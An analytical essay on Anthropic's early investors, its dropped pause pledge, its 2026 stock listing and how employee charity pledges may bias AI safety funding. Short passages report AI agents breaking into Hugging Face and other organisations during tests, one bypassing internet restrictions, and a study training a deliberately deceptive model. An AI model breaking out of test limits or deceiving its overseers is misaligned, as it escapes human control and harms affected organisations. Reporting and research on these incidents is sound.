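Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose 1998 proposal for digital money anticipated Bitcoin, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round. Anthropic had invited a number of people from effective altruism and related circles, and it seemed to him that the company wanted their implicit endorsement. He didn't want to signal that starting another AI company was good for safety, or that Anthropic's leaders would be careful enough. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour.

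Dai considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted people worried about AI to hold it to account. But as he remembers it, people like him would have invested through a separate company that pooled their money, and its manager would have cast all their votes. The manager wasn't known for worrying much about AI. Anthropic explained that start-ups commonly use this arrangement. Dai accepts that, but notes that such a company can also pass the votes on to its investors.

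Dai's account seems to have first appeared in public in 2023, and his view of Anthropic's motives is a guess. But Jaan Tallinn, who led the round, treats the account as true. Before he invested, he had the same worry about signalling approval, and he discussed the investment at the time with critics of the AI companies. He thinks pointing to investors who cared about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

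One commenter suggested that Dai could have invested and announced that his investment was not an endorsement. Another doubted that this would have worked, because start-ups tend to leave critical investors out of later rounds and implicitly expect them to keep quiet. The second commenter also claimed that most of Anthropic's early talent joined because people in AI safety seemed to approve of the company, and that their approval therefore accounts for much of its value.

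That's plausible for the first few dozen employees, many of whom came from the same circles as the investors, but much less plausible for the thousands who joined after Anthropic became a commercial success.

Joining a company can have the same effect as investing in it. Joe Carlsmith acknowledged this concern in his essay about joining Anthropic. Readers of the essay know he doesn't approve of everything Anthropic does, but many other people will hear only that a well-known philosopher who worries about AI took a job there.

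Whether an endorsement speeds up AI development also depends on what the new recruits would have done otherwise. Suppose Carlsmith's move persuades five engineers to join Anthropic. If they would have gone to OpenAI, Anthropic has five more people, but the leading companies have no more in total. If they would have done safety research at a university, the leading companies have five more people and independent research has five fewer.

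### Would venture capitalists have funded Anthropic anyway?

Critics argue that Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the staff who followed them helped create another competitor in a dangerous race. These critics think people worried about AI should have agreed not to support a new company. One accepted that this would have alienated Anthropic's founders and left the safety community without its influence over them, but still thought withholding support would have been better.

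Tallinn replied that Anthropic's founders would have raised the same amount elsewhere, perhaps at a higher valuation, since venture capitalists funded several other companies started by former OpenAI staff. He doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused to invest. The critic then conceded that venture capitalists were probably interested enough in 2021 for Anthropic to raise a few hundred million dollars.

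A similar company provides some evidence for Tallinn's view. Inflection AI, which a co-founder of DeepMind helped start in 2022, raised $225 million that year, before ChatGPT made AI fashionable. Inflection had different founders and raised this money a year after Anthropic's first round, but its example suggests that someone else would probably have funded Anthropic's team, which had helped build GPT-3.

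The argument has mostly been about Tallinn's investment, which was smaller than FTX's $500 million. Anthropic would presumably have found FTX's money harder to replace quickly, so if safety-minded investors did speed the company up, FTX may have contributed more than Tallinn.

Tallinn does accept one form of the criticism. Suppose four investors who worry about AI each consider putting $30 million into a company, and each correctly expects that the other three would cover any gap. Each can say that refusing alone would change nothing, but if all four refuse, the company is short of $120 million. So Tallinn thinks it is fair to judge him by the policy that people like him follow, as well as by what his own money did. Dai, whose refusal prompted this admission, doesn't rely on that argument. He suspects that people differ too much for one person's choice to be evidence of another's. The argument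 is also weaker if ordinary venture capitalists would have supplied the $120 million.

Several kinds of evidence could settle much of the dispute:

- **Offers Anthropic turned down in early 2021.** If ordinary venture funds had offered similar terms in writing, Tallinn is right about the money. A long search with few offers would support his critics.
- **The early employees' other options.** Anthropic's first fifty or so staff could say whether the investors' names affected their decision, and where they would have worked otherwise.
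- **Rivals' reactions.** Internal messages might show that OpenAI or Google trained or released a model sooner because of Anthropic.

None of this is public, and publishing it wouldn't show whether Anthropic has done more good than harm, which depends on how valuable its safety research is. Anthropic has long argued that it can't lead on safety without building advanced models itself. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 example in which Evan Hubinger planned to train a deliberately deceptive version of Claude and see whether ordinary safety training removed the deception. An experiment like this needs a capable model, but not necessarily the most capable one. Tallinn himself says it is often hard to tell whether spending in this field does good or harm.

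### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A safety-minded owner who helped a company grow might still justify that help if the company later refuses to race its competitors. Anthropic appeared to promise this in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. The company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports.

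Anthropic's reason was that a company can hardly keep such a promise when its competitors haven't made it. If a careful company stops alone, it argued, a less careful one takes the lead and the world is no safer. The newsletter Memorandum accepts that the argument is coherent but says that every participant in every arms race has used it.

In a simple model, a pause by the leading company delays dangerous AI by the length of the pause or the length of the company's lead, whichever is shorter. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six. The rival then reaches dangerous AI three months later than Anthropic would have, so the delay is only three months. If Anthropic had no lead, its pause would cause no delay.

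The model leaves out some possible benefits of stopping alone, such as rivals feeling less pressure to hurry or governments taking the danger more seriously. But it broadly supports Anthropic's reasoning. It also implies that if Anthropic is three months ahead, dangerous AI will arrive up to three months earlier because Anthropic exists. The company and its defenders therefore can't consistently claim both that it leads the field and that it hasn't sped the field up.

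Outsiders also can't easily check the new condition, because Anthropic decides what counts as a significant lead and they don't know exactly what its rivals are developing. In late October, thezvi judged that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was clearly the best available, but it is unknown whether Anthropic was also ahead on unreleased models.

The rewrite also shows a limit of personal promises. In 2025, an Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 said he had written down in advance what would make him quit, and that he would not count his pay or his pledged donations as reasons to stay. One of his conditions was a severe or deliberate violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy. But a company doesn't violate its policy by formally changing it, so an employee who wants to guard against such changes would have to write down which parts of the policy must remain.

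### Amodei's call to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic filed its first confidential papers for a stock market listing. Three days later it published *When AI Builds Itself*, which argued that the world should keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical newsletter essay, compares the two documents and argues that the value of the shares depends on AI development never stopping.

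Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it improves its models, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed his call for a coordinated slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

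Ten days later Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports Anthropic's explanation that Amodei's call for a slowdown mainly concerned future models, rather than today's, that could fully automate AI research and for which current safety measures are inadequate. That is consistent with releasing Opus 5.5, and a model's danger is a better reason to hold it back than its release date. But the distinction allowed Anthropic to call for a slowdown without delaying any product it was ready to sell.

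It would also be hard for Anthropic to slow down when such models do arrive. According to thezvi, the core plan in its prospectus is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. So its business depends on the same development that its chief executive wants the industry to slow. thezvi also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept the evaluators but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

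Anthropic warns investors that rivals without similar safety measures could improve their models faster than it does, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The article also reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the last quarter's revenue. Many customers move from one version of Claude to the next, so a six-month pause wouldn't necessarily cost Anthropic that much revenue. But if rivals kept releasing better models, some customers would leave. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts, the Los Angeles Times reports.

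Anthropic's bills would continue during a pause. The *Wall Street Journal* report puts its cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, more than the company earned in the year to September. Anthropic could use some of the computers to serve existing customers, but it agreed to pay for them on the assumption that it would keep growing.

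David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic is asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that its models could develop faster than it can put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News (*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

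Anthropic says that building safe systems is a shared responsibility and that the market will reward it. The market probably does sometimes, because companies don't want to buy software that breaks into other people's computers. It is less likely to reward protection against a danger that falls mainly on people who aren't customers. According to Dagens PS, Anthropic also tells investors that its safety work takes a lot of resources and may not pay off.

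Some critics suspect that the warnings are advertising. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of AI researchers' posts about extinction might be "PR and marketing" ahead of the listings. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic used its prospectus to play down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, so as to look like a normal company.

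Amodei's essay carried some financial risk for him. According to Dagens PS, shares in AI companies fell sharply after he, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace. Anthropic was about to sell shares itself. He owns about 1.4% of the company, so he would lose roughly $1.4 billion for every $100 billion its value fell. But the slowdown he asked for would also apply to his competitors, so it would cost Anthropic far less than stopping alone. A promise to stop for a set time if certain rivals did the same would be better evidence of his intentions, because he would have to keep it if they agreed.

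### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some work in 2026. Much of that work involved *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts.

| Company | Announced | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 31 August | External tests of its models' hacking abilities, and training in its riskier practice environments | Several weeks |
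| OpenAI | 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | 18 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | By 25 September | All other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | Until it had more safeguards |

Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days after that pause.

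By then Anthropic had no pledge to pause, so its pause was voluntary. That's some evidence that its leaders will give up training time for safety. But the pause was short and covered only part of its work, and Anthropic still released Opus 5.5 three weeks after announcing the pause.

Each company had also just had an embarrassing accident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Any company whose software did this would have good reason to stop and fix the problem, whoever owned it, because lawsuits and angry customers could cost more than a few weeks of training.

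OpenAI announced longer and broader pauses than Anthropic, and it cancelled a model while Anthropic launched one. If safety-minded owners made a company more willing to stop, one would expect Anthropic to have paused more. Anthropic's founders control the general shareholder vote, several of its earliest investors worried about AI, and its staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" at about three times the rate of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's largest shareholders include Microsoft and other investors with no particular history of concern about extinction.

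Several things could explain this. OpenAI had a more serious accident and was under Senate investigation. The rule that its directors must disregard profit in safety decisions could also matter more than who owns the shares. Anthropic's staff might have prevented problems that would have forced it to stop, and outsiders wouldn't see those. Two companies in one summer are too few to separate these causes, but the pauses don't support the idea that safety-minded owners make a company quicker to stop.

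In June, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, but Altman later called a listing this year "ill-advised", Yeni Şafak reports. Anthropic went ahead with its listing. Its founders can still outvote every public shareholder, so they could accept a fall in the share price to delay a dangerous model. But the company would still have to pay for computers it had already ordered, and several thousand employees would see their own shares lose value.

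## How does this wealth affect the funding and criticism of AI safety work?

A fall in Anthropic's share price would also hurt people who own none of its stock, because the founders and many employees have promised much of their equity to charity. Some of that money will probably go to organisations that test, study or criticise AI companies, including Anthropic.

### How much have they promised, and how firmly?

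The commitments range from irrevocable gifts to intentions that could change. The share counts below are rough, and the values use the 4 December closing price of $126.

| Commitment | Shares | Value | Who chooses the recipients | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | 1.34 billion | $169 billion | Each founder | A promise, apart from shares already given |
| Staff pledges | 240 million | $30 billion | Each employee | A pledge until the employee hands over the shares |
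| Anthropic's matching gifts | 550 million | $69 billion | Presumably the employee whose gift it matches | Due when the employee gives |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 million | $107 billion | Anthropic | Inside the company until Anthropic gives it away |

KSL values the founders' pledge at $112 billion, using the offer price of $83. Very little of it is irrevocable so far. Dario Amodei has put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, about 2% of what he has promised. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes.

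Anthropic matches employees' donations of shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays estimates by TechCrunch. The company has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. About half of its employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

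TechCrunch estimated the staff pledges at $23 billion and the match at $53 billion when shares were priced at about $95. If Anthropic reserved roughly what it expects to owe, about 155 million of the 240 million pledged shares qualify for the higher matching rate, which goes to longer-serving staff. Those staff would then direct nearly four-fifths of the combined pledges and match. They joined when Anthropic was small and hired heavily from people worried about AI, and their views will influence the giving well out of proportion to their share of the workforce.

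The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and it gets 5% of Anthropic's shares (Sultan and Shah, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*). It isn't a nonprofit, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund*. A charity must serve its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can sue it if it doesn't. Because the fund is a subsidiary, Anthropic's board has the final say over it unless the company gives that power to someone else.

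The board can add another 2% of the company for each 50% rise in its value. UA.News puts the first threshold at about $124.50 a share, just below the 4 December close. If that price holds, the board could add some 340 million shares worth over $40 billion, but it doesn't have to. So far Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying AI's effects on workers, about 0.25% of what the fund was worth in late November.

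Anthropic says its commitments cover roughly 20% of its shares in total. The rows of the table add up to just under 18%, so the claim seems fair, provided the founders keep their word.

Founders and employees can't transfer most of their shares until the lock-ups end, in the spring of 2027 for many employees and in November for the founders. A gift to a donor-advised fund may then stay there for years, because American law sets no deadline for passing it on to working charities.

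### Where will the money go?

According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, effective altruism will have an "outsized influence" on where employees give. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell have all publicly promised at least 10% of their income to effective charities. But the movement supports many causes. Woo, in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, describes charities seeking support from AI employees for work on wild animals, and KSL reports that groups fighting extreme poverty are also preparing for donations.

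Even a small part of this would greatly increase AI safety funding. If a tenth of the staff pledges and matching gifts went to AI safety over ten years, that would be about $1 billion a year at $126 a share. By comparison, ten large foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, launched a programme called Humanity AI in October 2025 to make AI serve the public. It has $500 million for five years, or $100 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025).

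Humanity AI also has ties to Anthropic. Two of its members, the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network, bought Anthropic shares in 2024, as their leaders explained in Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024). Omidyar also funds Humane Intelligence, which works with companies to check that their products are safe and ethical. Critics who want funding from a source with no stake in Anthropic therefore have fewer foundations to turn to than it may seem.

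### How can donors bias a field without giving instructions?

If a research group gets half its budget from Anthropic employees, its director may soften a paragraph about Anthropic, or check it more carefully than one about OpenAI, because she will need their support next year. This could happen even if none of them ever asks for anything. When she chooses the next project, a better way of testing models may seem easier to fund than a study of how to shut a company down. She may also hesitate to criticize Anthropic because her friends work there and her best researchers hope to.

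Donors can also change a field by choosing which groups grow, even if every researcher is honest and nobody changes their mind. Suppose half the field's money goes to groups that help companies test their models, and half to groups that want legal limits on building them. If funding for the testing groups grows by 20% a year and funding for the others by 5%, the testing groups will have about two-thirds of the money after five years.

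This kind of bias is especially hard to detect in AI safety because results are hard to check. A malaria charity can count deaths, but Campos and Schiff note in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the main harms the AI safety field is concerned about may only occur in the future, which limits what it can learn about which strategies work. People therefore rely on the judgement of experts, many of whom work or have worked for the companies.

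The close ties are also much older than Anthropic's wealth. Campos and Schiff describe how Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then the institute's main donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. They also cite a criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". People in such a field may agree with their donors because they all learned from the same few writers, so it would be a mistake to attribute all the agreement to money.

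### The debate among effective altruists

In 2025, effective altruists began arguing online about whether their movement as a whole had a conflict of interest. One participant thought that people who expected their allies' Anthropic shares to pay for their causes might be more lenient with Anthropic, be harsher on OpenAI, or slant policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. The participant also thought that outsiders would discount the movement's advice even without such bias, and that it would be hard to prove to them that the advice was sound. The participant suggested separating donors who hold Anthropic shares from the people who choose grants.

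In 2026 another writer went further and compared the situation to drug companies paying for doctors' education. On this view, the harm starts as soon as an organisation becomes less able to publish something that threatens its donors, even if it has nothing of that kind to publish. That's a reasonable worry, but nearly every charity depends on someone, so the definition would condemn most of them. The writer's predictions for the next five years are more useful, because people can check them:

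- Anthropic equity will supply more than 40% of the money that AI safety nonprofits receive.
- Groups that have recommended binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than the field.
- The model-testing nonprofit METR will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds government or other outside money.

The writer would accept that they were wrong if more than half of the money came from outside the industry and some of the research led to binding limits on Anthropic.

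The second prediction could come true because of tax and charity law, even if donors feel no loyalty to Anthropic. American donors get tax relief for gifts to charities, which may do only limited lobbying and can't support political candidates. Groups that mainly lobby have a different legal status, and donor-advised funds can rarely give to them. So a donor who wants strict AI laws may still end up funding research. Others in the debate said that this had already happened, and that research charities had plenty of money while advocacy groups were short of it.

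A psychologist in the same debate was more pessimistic. He expected the new money to pay for large numbers of technical researchers who would never call for a halt, while people who consider Anthropic as reckless as its rivals would be marginalized. But the money could help those people indirectly. Suppose an independent foundation gives $5 million to research and $5 million to campaigners. If Anthropic's staff take over the research funding, the foundation can give all $10 million to the campaigners. This depends on independent donors being willing to move their money, which is why one participant urged individual donors to stop supporting research and start supporting advocacy.

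This wealth can also fund critics directly. Jaan Tallinn, who owns roughly 1% of Anthropic, has been a major funder of the group that runs LessWrong. Its head, Oliver Habryka, publicly contradicted an Anthropic co-founder over the company's secret agreements. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety. Anthropic ranked first in the institute's summer 2025 index, but with only a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster. A sceptic could cite Anthropic's first place as a sign of bias, though its poor marks could be cited against that. The institute used a panel of outside experts, so the ranking probably doesn't reflect Tallinn's holding, but the tie gives readers a reason to check how the panel reached its grades.

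### Have donors or companies actually silenced anyone?

No Anthropic shareholder is publicly known to have withdrawn a grant because the recipient criticised the company. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the money hasn't arrived yet and a group that censored itself probably wouldn't announce it. Several incidents elsewhere show what such pressure can look like.

The New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, had received more than $21 million from Google and the family of its former chief executive, Eric Schmidt. In 2017 Barry Lynn, who ran its research on monopolies, praised a large European fine against Google. Schmidt expressed his displeasure, and within months Lynn's team had to leave. The think tank's president said Google had not asked for this and blamed Lynn's behaviour towards colleagues. Whichever account is right, other researchers there had seen a colleague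 forced out after he criticised a donor.

In one case at OpenAI, a critic risked losing a position rather than a grant or other money. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, co-wrote a paper for a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's caution over Claude. After it was published, Sam Altman complained that it had damaged the company, and reportedly discussed removing her from the board.

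The clearest example among evaluators is Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of very hard mathematics, and got access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract stopped it from disclosing OpenAI's role until OpenAI announced a model with an impressive score on the test, in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying. Epoch later admitted that it should have pushed harder for openness. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems, but for about six weeks after Epoch published the test, readers didn't know about OpenAI's role, which they needed to know to judge the test.

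### Coefficient Giving and its ties to Anthropic

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long been the largest funder of AI safety work. KSL reports that it has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. It has extensive personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, its former chief executive, married Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, and joined the company in early 2025. Joe Carlsmith made the same move later that year, and Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board while working on AI grants.

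Karnofsky no longer chooses grants there, so his marriage doesn't directly affect who gets money today. But people he hired and trained still work there. Applicants who want to criticise Anthropic will also know that the grantmaker's former head works at the company, and they might hesitate to apply even if the staff would gladly fund the criticism.

The grantmaker has usually dealt with such ties by disclosing them, as it did in 2017 on its page about the OpenAI grant. Karnofsky had explained this attitude in a 2016 essay on seeking rare, very large successes. He wrote that the organisation did not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or echo chambers, because a funder that backs neglected ideas early will inevitably know most of the few people who take them seriously. That policy was sensible when AI safety was a tiny field with little money, but it is much harder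 to defend when those few people own shares worth billions.

Most of the money Coefficient Giving distributes comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who dealt with their own conflict of interest by moving their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit. They can no longer profit from the shares, but if the nonprofit still holds them, it will have more to donate when their price rises. The couple haven't named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether it supports the same organisations as Coefficient Giving.

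A funder can also influence a field by leaving it. In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation stopped supporting several areas, including much of the community around LessWrong. Moskovitz cited limited attention and damage to the foundation's reputation, and there is no evidence that criticism of Anthropic played a part. Organisations that lost their main funder had to look quickly for new funders, and others saw how vulnerable they were to losing theirs.

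New donors could make everyone less dependent on this one couple. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July that the organization might grow a lot, but added, "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role." For a critic of Anthropic, though, swapping one donor with ties to the company for 2,000 of its employees has both a benefit and a drawback. The employees are less likely to act together, but all of them work for Anthropic.

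### Who pays for the evaluators?

Evaluators test AI models and report what they find, so they need to be able to publish bad news. The evaluator METR has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from many philanthropists. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had already sold her OpenAI shares.

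METR still depends on the companies for access to the models it evaluates, and a company that dislikes a report can offer less access to its next model. But refusing fees removes one pressure, because METR can lose a company's cooperation without having to dismiss staff.

The matching scheme creates a new problem for evaluators that refuse company money. Suppose an early Anthropic employee recommends a $4 million gift to one of them from a donor-advised fund. The employee gave $1 million, and Anthropic added $3 million. The gift is much safer than a contract because the employee chose the recipient and Anthropic can't take the money back, but three-quarters of it started as Anthropic's stock. An evaluator needs to decide in advance whether it would accept such a gift, because the decision will be much harder once it has an offer.

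Government money avoids this difficulty. Britain's AI Security Institute gets its budget from taxpayers, so a fall in Anthropic's share price wouldn't directly affect it. But ministers can change the institute's priorities, and it too relies on companies for access to unreleased models.

### Why might a worried donor buy AI shares on purpose?

Some donors hold AI shares because they expect to need the money most if AI advances quickly, a strategy called *mission hedging*. Suppose a foundation has $100 million and thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. Each million dollars it spends on safety does three units of good if progress is fast, because the danger is urgent, and one unit if progress is slow. Suppose also that the foundation can hold either safe bonds or AI shares, and that both have the same average return.

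| Investment | Money if AI is fast | Money if AI is slow | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $100 million | $100 million | ½ × 100 × 3 + ½ × 100 × 1 = 200 |
| AI shares | $160 million | $40 million | ½ × 160 × 3 + ½ × 40 × 1 = 260 |

The shares do 30% more good with the same average return, because they provide more money in the situation where it matters most. If their average return is also higher, the case for holding them is stronger. In a 2024 discussion, one investor argued that if AI became transformative, a donor who avoided AI shares might give up more than 90% of the possible returns.

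Critics replied that a donor who wants to slow AI down shouldn't profit when it speeds up. If the foundation in the example campaigns for strict laws and they turn fast progress into slow progress, its fund shrinks from $160 million to $40 million. In theory the foundation shouldn't mind, since the danger has fallen too, but its staff would have to cut two-thirds or more of their grants and might start to find reasons why the laws were unwise. One participant suggested holding the shares in a charitable account, so that nobody gained personally. Another answered that dreaming of giving away a billion dollars can also bias people.

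The example also assumes that money is more useful when AI is fast. This was more plausible when few safety donors owned AI shares. Now Anthropic's founders and staff will have far more to give if AI booms, and they may fund all the best safety projects before the foundation can. Suppose each million therefore does only one unit of good when AI is fast, but three when it is slow and other donors have run out of money. The AI shares then produce 140 units of good, while the bonds still produce 200. A donor who wants to protect the field as a whole may therefore do best to own assets other than AI shares.

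### What happens to safety budgets if AI shares crash?

AI shares were already volatile before Anthropic listed. In NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026), Jim Angel, a markets specialist at Georgetown University, said "there's concern that we may be in an AI bubble". Anthropic's shares have since traded at both $73.85 and $126 within two weeks. At the lower price, the staff pledges and matching gifts would be worth about $58 billion rather than $100 billion.

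AI shares can fall much further than that. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost more than half its value in 2018 and again in 2022. One writer calculated from 2024 option prices that its shares had about a 15% chance of halving within a year. If a safety group with a $10 million budget gets $6 million from people with AI shares, and those people halve their gifts after a crash, the group loses 30% of its income. It would be asking other donors for help while their investments were falling too.

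Safety organisations have lost a major funder before. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had committed roughly $160 million in grants by September 2022. Two months later FTX collapsed and the fund's entire staff resigned. Some recipients never got the money they had planned on, and others worried that the bankruptcy estate would demand back what they had received. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too much on any one funder. But having many donors gives less protection if they all own Anthropic shares, because a fall in the share price would hit them all at once.

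Some crashes in AI shares would mean that AI is advancing more slowly, so the field would need less money. A supporter of mission hedging would say this is probably what a crash means, but Anthropic's shares could also fall because interest rates rise or because a less careful rival builds a better model. If a rival did that, AI would be just as dangerous and safety groups would have much less to spend. A crash could also make people who had warned about AI look like alarmists, which would make it harder for them to raise money or pass laws.

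Recipients can protect themselves by selling donated shares at once and keeping a year or two of expenses in cash. Donors can do the same inside a donor-advised fund as soon as their lock-up ends. Those who sell early miss any further rise in the share price.

### How do opponents use these ties?

Opponents of AI regulation have put a lot of emphasis on this money. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* happens when companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Two years earlier, Politico had reported that Open Philanthropy, which had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices. Critics quoted in the article thought the advisers were directing attention towards remote dangers and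 towards licences that would protect the leading companies.

The accusation is plausible for some kinds of rules. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.03% of Anthropic's yearly revenue of about $35 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million. Anthropic could benefit overall from such a law despite its cost.

But a law can exempt small companies. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In a statement about its donation to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, Anthropic says transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models, and that good policy means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". The Business Times reports that Anthropic also gave lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block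 a model that might kill or injure more than 50 people. Such a law would be a real risk for a company whose plans depend on releasing new models every few months.

Commercial motives are harder to rule out in Anthropic's position on chips. In a later statement about the same group, Anthropic supports tighter export controls on advanced chips and measures against *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Both would hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors. They may also improve security, but a sceptic can reasonably ask for evidence from someone who doesn't gain from them.

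Anthropic has ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. This doesn't restrict how the company spends its other money, as its support for Public First Action shows, or how employees spend the cash from their own shares.

Companies have also questioned their critics' funding. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, including Encode and The Midas Project, for information about their funders and any links to Musk. OpenAI said this was a normal part of litigation, but the recipients, some of which had only a handful of staff, called it intimidation. Joshua Achiam, who owned OpenAI shares worth a great deal of money, said publicly that it didn't "seem great". A court may have good reasons to ask who funds a campaign, but answering such a demand can cost a small charity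 more than its critics have to spend.

The people who attack these ties often have stakes of their own, so if owning AI shares were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit theirs too. In late 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Sacks had kept investments in hundreds of technology companies with links to AI. He denied any conflict. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have put tens of millions of dollars into Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws.

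Financial ties matter more when others can't check a claim. When Anthropic says that its unpublished tests justify a new law, people have to trust the company, and its finances are a good reason to want an outside check. Who paid for the research matters much less when an academic shows that a published model helps users break into computers, because others can repeat the test. Anthropic's money also can't explain why people feared AI in the first place, since Yudkowsky was warning in the 2000s, long before Anthropic existed, that AI could kill everyone.

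## Which rules reduce the conflicts, and at what cost?

Some rules leave a conflict of interest in place but require people to disclose it or hand the decision to someone else. Others remove the conflict, usually by making the person give up shares, and tend to cost more. Most professions start with disclosure because it is cheap. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy relies on it.

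### Does disclosure help?

In theory, people who know that an adviser has a conflict can discount the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. An estimator glimpsed each jar from a distance and earned more for guessing its value accurately. An adviser, who could study the jar closely, suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this second arrangement.

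| What paid the adviser more | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.50 | $14.20 |
| A high estimate, with no disclosure | $20.20 | $16.80 |
| A high estimate, with disclosure | $24.20 | $18.10 |

Disclosure led advisers to add another $4 to the figures they suggested. Estimators who had been warned took off only about $2.70 more than those who hadn't, so their guesses were still higher. The warned estimators also earned less. The researchers suggest that advisers who have given a warning feel entitled to exaggerate, and also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect.

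Later work qualifies this result. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers found that people discount biased advice better when they can compare it with unbiased advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars to study advisers with reputations to protect. They also conclude that compulsory disclosure can make bias worse, but that disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. In other experiments, advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they had to disclose it. A researcher might similarly turn down shares if every safety report she signed had to state how many she owned.

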